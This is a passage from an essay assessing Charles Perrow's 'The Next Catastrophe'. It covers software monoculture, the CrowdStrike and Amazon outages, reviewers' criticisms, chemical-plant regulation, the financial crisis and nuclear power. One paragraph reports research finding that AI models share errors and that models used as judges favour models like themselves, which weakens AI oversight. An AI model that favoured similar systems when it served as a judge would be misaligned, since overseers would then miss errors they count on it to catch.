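A trade group that included Microsoft dismissed the Geer report as "marketing by fear", as Mark reported in *Microsoft* (2003). One such group blamed human error and recommended better training. Perrow replied that companies had long blamed operators for accidents, and that investigators should ask what in the system made mistakes easy (p. 260). The Slammer worm supports his argument. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the attack, yet the worm still got into the company's own network, and Microsoft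 admitted that patching was too complicated.

Researchers at George Mason University accepted that Windows was insecure but argued that it could not bring down the internet. They estimated that a product must run on more than 43% of a network's nodes before one attack can cause massive failure. Microsoft had 97% of desktops but only 21% of web servers, Netcraft reported, so the researchers expected the core to keep running "even if there is nobody left to send traffic". Hospitals and banks that relied on those desktops would still be harmed. Slammer also slowed or disabled as many as five of the internet's thirteen root servers, according to a security company that Perrow cites. A flaw in one company's product could therefore affect the core through the traffic it generated.

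The software engineer David Parnas doubted that diversity would help. Perrow had argued for smaller targets in the July 2007 issue of Communications of the ACM, and Parnas's column followed in August. Parnas argued that diversity improves reliability only if the rest of the system can manage without the failed part, the parts fail independently, their designs really differ, and they work well together. He thought computer systems met none of these conditions. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could file a return, and a different operating system in Ireland would not have helped. He added that Unix, Linux and Apple's system were much alike, and that programmers often overlook the same cases. He compared a badly coordinated mix of systems to making 30% of drivers use the other side of the road.

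Parnas is right about networks in which everything must work. His objection is weaker for separate hospitals or power companies, which can often carry on when another one fails. His doubt about independence applies more widely, and a Cisco engineer, Damir Rajnovic, gave Perrow a good example. Many competing companies used the same free encryption code, OpenSSL, so a flaw in it affected all their products. Perrow called code sharing a small problem compared with integration, and in chapter 8 he used the OpenSSL project as an example of the promise of open source. In 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers across the internet.

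Microsoft found an easier way to add diversity. According to eWeek, it announced in 2006 that Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code in memory. An attack that depends on finding code at a particular address works on some machines and fails on others, even though they all run the same programs. Scrambling doesn't prevent errors that occur wherever the code is in memory, such as the one that caused the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

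### Why was there so little damage?

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later found three weaknesses in their argument. He notes that a virulent worm called Storm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and two or three systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potatoes.

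In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) asks why a monoculture covering 90% of operating systems had not caused far more damage. His answer, which closely follows Schneier's first point, is that operating systems are only one part of a larger system, and the defences and configurations around them vary. He concludes that the internet is "a remarkably robust distributed system". This is a considerable concession, since chapter 8 had treated Windows' market share as a fair measure of the danger.

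Perrow continued to criticize integrated design, now citing studies by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one part of a program affects other parts. They compared similar products and found that changes spread less in open-source programs written by scattered volunteers than in programs written by a single team in one place. A company could also choose a modular design. The Mozilla browser became more modular than Linux after a major rewrite.

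These studies show that integration has a drawback, but not that it makes software easier to attack. MacCormack's team did not study security, and they could not examine Windows because Microsoft kept its code secret. Perrow inferred that a design that limits the spread of a change's effects would also limit how far an intruder could get. That is plausible, but an intruder who steals an administrator's password can often get past the boundaries between modules.

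Perrow also wrote that a software failure killing 1,000 people or more might be only "five or ten years perhaps" away. He had made the same forecast in his 2008 draft, so the ten years ended in 2018 for the draft and in 2021 for the later version. Nobody has documented a software failure that killed 1,000 people, by 2021 or since. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The draft gave little basis for the forecast. It cited a Canadian study of 347 critical infrastructure failures between 1994 and 2005, which caused few deaths.

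### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon program. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on them. In August, CrowdStrike reported that new detection rules required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon looked for the missing one in memory it should not have read, and the computer crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so tests had missed the mismatch.

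CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart and needed repair by hand. The company had sent the update to all its Windows customers at once, and it has since introduced staged releases.

The failure supports Perrow's claim about shared flaws, but the shared product that failed was Falcon rather than Windows. More than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, so the market share of Windows was a poor guide to the damage. It mattered more that many vital services had chosen the same security company. Diversity did help, because the update did not affect Apple or Linux computers. In *Depend on Microsoft?*, Strassmann (2004) had imagined an attacker rigging a Microsoft update to destroy the company's software everywhere. The 2024 disruption was also worldwide, but it came from an honest mistake by a much smaller company.

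The case is also good evidence about integration. Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its mistake stopped the whole computer. Security companies wanted access to the kernel because it let them watch every other program, as Stratechery explains; Microsoft had not put Falcon there to keep out competitors. Symantec and McAfee, two of these companies, objected angrily when Microsoft introduced PatchGuard, a feature meant to stop outsiders from altering the kernel. Perrow quoted McAfee's complaint in 2008 as evidence against Microsoft. Here, more separation would have meant less access for competitors.

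### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world. In its report, Amazon traced the outage to the address record that other programs used to find a database service called DynamoDB. Three copies of an automatic program updated this record independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up. This left the record empty, and the automatic system could not repair it.

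Engineers restored the database in about three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual machines had built up a backlog it could not clear, and full recovery took until the following afternoon.

This comes close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. A delay and a routine clean-up, each harmless alone, combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the spare copies meant to provide safety helped cause the failure. The damage spread because many customers with different software depended on the same service in one place. Amazon's other regions mostly kept working. Dispersal can therefore work inside a single large company, and breaking up Amazon would not have protected customers who kept everything in Virginia.

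In 2011, Perrow expected cloud computing to break the Windows monopoly and reduce intrusions. His 2007 warning about a new monopoly has held up better, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google now share most of the market. Size has not guaranteed good security. After hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, a US government review board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft", as quoted by Project DISCO, a site run by the trade association that published the Geer report. In late 2024, federal reviewers of another Microsoft cloud product reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its security, according to a ProPublica investigation quoted in Schneier's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026). Both cases fit Perrow's view that a dominant supplier can sell products without making them very secure.

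### Shared errors in AI models

Researchers have found that competing AI models share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A company that uses one supplier's model to check another's will therefore miss more errors than it would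 if the two failed independently.

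## How the book was received, and how Perrow developed it after 2007

Reviewers of *The Next Catastrophe* mostly agreed with Perrow that American organisations often fail and that hazards have become more concentrated. They were less sure that the country could shrink its targets, or that doing so would make people safer. Perrow had answered some of their objections in the book, and he answered others in a 2012 essay.

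### What reviewers praised

*Choice*, which reviews books for university libraries, named *The Next Catastrophe* an outstanding academic title of 2007. Sociologists praised Perrow's account of the problem. The reviewer in the *American Journal of Sociology* found his three kinds of vulnerability "well stated", and the one in *Social Forces* thought he "amply describes" how agencies fail to plan for serious threats. The publisher chose these quotations for its publicity, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, so they probably make the reviews look more favourable than they were. For example, the publicity quotes Kathleen Tierney's praise for *Normal Accidents* in *The American Prospect* but none of her criticism of the later work.

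Critics disagreed about which chapters were best. Ben Wisner, a disaster researcher, called the history of FEMA "solid" in his Times Higher Education review, *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (2007). The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) found few original insights in that history and recommended the official reports on September 11 and Katrina instead. The same reviewer preferred the chapters on the electricity grid and the internet, and thought those on nuclear power and chemicals mostly repeated *Normal Accidents*.

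Stockton's *Book Review* (2007) contains the most specific praise. Stockton compared Perrow's proposals with federal departments' plans for protecting seventeen kinds of infrastructure. The government withheld ten of the plans from the public, including those for nuclear power and electricity. Stockton found that the freight-rail plan left out Perrow's proposals and that the information technology plan did nothing to reduce dependence on Windows. He had a professional tie to Perrow through Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Stockton worked there, and Stanford FSI's *Charles Perrow*, a notice of the updated edition, describes Perrow as affiliated with the centre.

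### Would anyone shrink the targets?

The physicist Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist of IBM, thought Perrow had undermined his own remedy. In Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that if executives have other priorities, agencies perform poorly and Congress fails to regulate, then target reduction "will remain a mirage" too.

Perrow writes in chapter 1 that American attitudes to markets and regulation changed quickly from the 1970s, so they could change again. That is a reason to think reform is possible, but it leaves open how to bring it about. A better reply is that target reduction requires less of an organisation than prevention does. A company must maintain a chlorine tank properly for as long as it stands, but only has to remove it once. A government that works well only occasionally can still make lasting changes when it does.

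Branscomb was especially doubtful that anyone could stop people from moving to dangerous places. According to Understanding Society, Perrow would make owners pay realistic prices for flood insurance so that fewer people build there. Congress tried this in 2012 by ordering the federal insurance programme to phase out many subsidies, but reversed much of the change in 2014 after homeowners protested. FEMA began setting premiums closer to each property's risk in 2021, with limits on yearly increases. This change came more slowly than Perrow wanted, but it did not require a new electoral system.

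Branscomb proposed building trust between government and industry rather than tightening regulation. Companies know their own weaknesses, but without secret intelligence they cannot judge how likely an attack is. A company that spends heavily on safety may also lose business to a competitor that does not, so he wanted government and industry to agree on how to keep competition fair. He expected companies to be less willing to cooperate if whole industries were threatened with restructuring.

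Sharing intelligence would help a company protect itself but give it little new reason to protect its neighbours from a leak. Cooperation was also already federal policy. The freight-rail plan committed officials to working with sixteen large railroad companies and industry lobbyists, and Microsoft was a partner in the plan for information technology. Stockton looked for Perrow's measures in these two plans and did not find them. The problem of unfair competition is an argument for regulation, since a rule that binds every company removes the advantage of spending less on safety.

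### The chemical-plant rules after 2007

Stockton was more hopeful because Congress was already acting. Environmental and workers' groups supported the 2007 measure to let states set stricter rules for chemical plants. Stockton attributed its success partly to the appeal to national security and partly to the Democrats' victory in the 2006 elections.

The provision became law in December 2007, in a spending bill that President Bush signed. It let states set stricter rules than the federal ones unless the two actually conflicted. The federal rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required high-risk plants to prepare security plans. Congress had barred DHS from requiring any particular security measure, so the department could not order a plant to use a safer chemical or store less of a dangerous one.

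The rules did give owners a reason to do so, because they covered only plants that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical. DHS later reported that thousands of plants had reduced or changed their stocks. Some of this was probably real target reduction. But a plant can also get below the limit by taking smaller deliveries more often, which puts more of the chemical on the road or railway at any time.

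The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the main chemical-industry association wanted it renewed, but one senator blocked a quick vote. The industry's campaign money cannot explain the lapse. Its support for renewal better fits Branscomb's hope for cooperation, though companies had less reason to oppose rules that could not force them to change what they stored.

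### Does dispersal reduce risk or move it?

The reviewer in American Scientist argued that lowering density only moves vulnerability to other places, other parts of the economy or a later time. Perrow's proposal to send chlorine trains around cities would move the risk elsewhere, but an accident there would probably harm fewer people.

Suppose the direct route is 100 miles long. A leak would reach 10,000 people on the 20 miles that run through a city, and 100 people on the 80 miles that run through the countryside. A 150-mile detour runs only through the countryside. If a leak is equally likely on every mile, one is 50% more likely on the detour because it is 50% longer.

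Multiplying the miles by the people within reach lets us compare the average number of people exposed. The direct route gives 20 × 10,000 + 80 × 100, or 208,000. The detour gives 150 × 100, or 15,000, which is about 93% less. The detour removes most of the risk but shifts a small part to people along it, who didn't face it before and may have only a volunteer fire brigade. Worn rural track would reduce the benefit, but the detour would need nearly fourteen times as many leaks per mile to cancel it.

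The same reviewer complained that Perrow does not define vulnerability, which makes some of his proposals hard to judge. A smaller New Orleans, for example, would put fewer people in danger, but the port and the trade that depends on it would be just as exposed.

Social scientists also use "vulnerability" to describe how badly a particular group would suffer in a given disaster. A household without a car or savings is more vulnerable to a flood than its richer neighbours. Perrow's remedy would put fewer such households in the path of a flood, but it would not help the remaining ones escape or recover.

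### Why power concentrates

Wisner objected that Perrow does not explain why economic and political power has become more concentrated. In chapter 1, Perrow does point to deregulation and weaker antitrust enforcement. But he also argues that powerful companies obtain deregulation, so this explanation is partly circular.

Perrow's 2012 essay, *Getting to Catastrophe*, went further back and connected his work on disasters with his earlier history of American corporations. US railroads began as many small organisations, most at least partly public. After privatisation, mergers left a few giant companies that made most of their money from long-distance freight. They therefore favoured national centres for goods such as grain, meat and steel over regional ones, and bought out regional lines that were sometimes safer and more efficient. For recent decades, Perrow emphasised that companies had turned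 from banks to the stock market for capital, which encouraged them to pursue short-term profits. This account answers Wisner more fully, though it is brief.

Tierney made a related charge in The American Prospect, writing that Perrow's book and two others she reviewed with it all "skirt around" the political and economic origins of vulnerability. That is unfair to Perrow. According to Stockton, Perrow finds that companies in every industry he examines lobbied Congress to weaken regulation. Perrow also blames "powerful local growth policies" for losses on dangerous land, and he ends each of his chapters on disasters with a call for better regulation.

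Tierney's claim that disasters have little political importance except to their victims is harder to answer. She reasons that the American economy can absorb hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Perrow expects the yearly cost of disasters to show that smaller targets make economic sense. But the people who pay are often not those who profited from the building. A developer may sell a house years before a flood, leaving the owner, insurers and taxpayers to pay for the damage. Public financing of congressional campaigns would do little about this, since local governments make many of the decisions about where people can build.

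### Newspapers and factual errors

Wisner and the American Scientist reviewer complained that Perrow relied on newspapers and neglected academic research on disasters. Among the omissions, Wisner listed Ted Steinberg's history *Acts of God* and the Social Science Research Council's essays on Katrina. Richard Sylves disagreed in the *Review of Policy Research*. In a line used to publicize the book, he praised its "solid body of factual information" from original documents, interviews and secondary sources.

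Chapter 1 has evidence for both views. Perrow bases his account of how people behave in disasters on research by Enrico Quarantelli, Lee Clarke and Tierney herself, but he cites the *New York Times* on waste in hurricane aid. Newspapers were a reasonable source for events only a year or two old, but they are weaker evidence for his general claims about why organisations fail.

The reviewer in American Scientist also found factual errors. Perrow writes that FEMA waited for North Carolina to request help after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, but the storm came ashore in South Carolina and FEMA was waiting for officials there. He also writes that Senator Ernest Hollings, who called FEMA "the sorriest bunch of bureaucratic jackasses I've ever known", was from Florida, but Hollings was from South Carolina. Neither mistake affects Perrow's point that FEMA waited for days. His claim that the Slammer worm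 disabled a nuclear plant is a more serious error, because it exaggerates the danger.

Perrow later worked with some of the researchers in this field. The geographer Susan Cutter's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2017 article about FEMA under the Trump administration that he wrote with her, Wisner and five others.

### The 2011 preface and the financial crisis

The 2011 paperback opens with a new preface of about forty pages on the financial crisis, the BP oil spill and global warming. Finance was a new subject for the book, which had no chapter on it in 2007.

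Perrow wrote in the 2012 essay that he did not consider the 2008 crisis a normal accident, because many people had seen it coming. The banks' own risk assessors, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett had warned of it. Goldman Sachs even bet against the loans it was selling to clients. Complexity made fraud easier and tight coupling spread the losses, but Perrow thought firms ignored the warnings because they were making so much money.

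He also treated the old separation between commercial and investment banking as a kind of modular design. After the Great Depression, American law kept ordinary deposits and loans apart from most trading in securities. In 1999, Congress let the same firm do both, and Perrow argued that the riskier and more profitable business then took over.

The crisis only partly supports this argument. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose collapses did much to spread the panic, were investment banks that had not merged with large commercial ones. They and many other firms held similar mortgage investments and paid for them with short-term loans. Like chemical tanks on the same floodplain, they could fail together, so smaller banks with the same investments would not have been much safer.

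The BP spill began in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers. Perrow again blamed management. Target reduction is difficult here because nobody can divide the reservoir from which oil can escape. The main choices are to regulate drilling more strictly or not to drill.

Global warming fits the book's argument less easily, because emissions come from many vehicles, buildings and factories, with no single concentrated source to shrink. Moving people away from exposed coasts would limit the damage from rising seas but would not reduce emissions. Perrow's concern with political power is more relevant, since large energy companies have opposed limits on emissions.

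### Abandoning nuclear power

Wisner was disappointed that Perrow no longer called for people to give up complex and tightly coupled technologies. He considered the new conclusion "not at all radical". Branscomb, by contrast, thought Perrow's hopes depended on "a strong political swing to the left".

Perrow had not changed his mind about nuclear power by 2012, when he wrote that systems that could not be decentralised or rebuilt from modules, such as existing nuclear plants, "simply should be abandoned". He recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. The Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

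Perrow blamed both Chernobyl and Fukushima on bad management and did not consider them normal accidents. Fukushima's operator admitted to evading regulations and training workers poorly. Perrow's verdict on Chernobyl is more debatable, because international investigators later put much of the blame on the reactor's design. If he was right about both, better management could have prevented the disasters, and his forecast came true for a different reason from the one in his theory.

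His case for closing nuclear plants therefore depends less on complexity than on how organisations behave. He reasons, as in *The Next Catastrophe*, that if some operators will always ignore warnings, it is dangerous to give them anything that could cause a catastrophe when they do. His case still requires a comparison with other sources of electricity. Nuclear plants emit very little carbon, and Perrow did not say what should replace them, although he called global warming the "last catastrophe" in the same essay.
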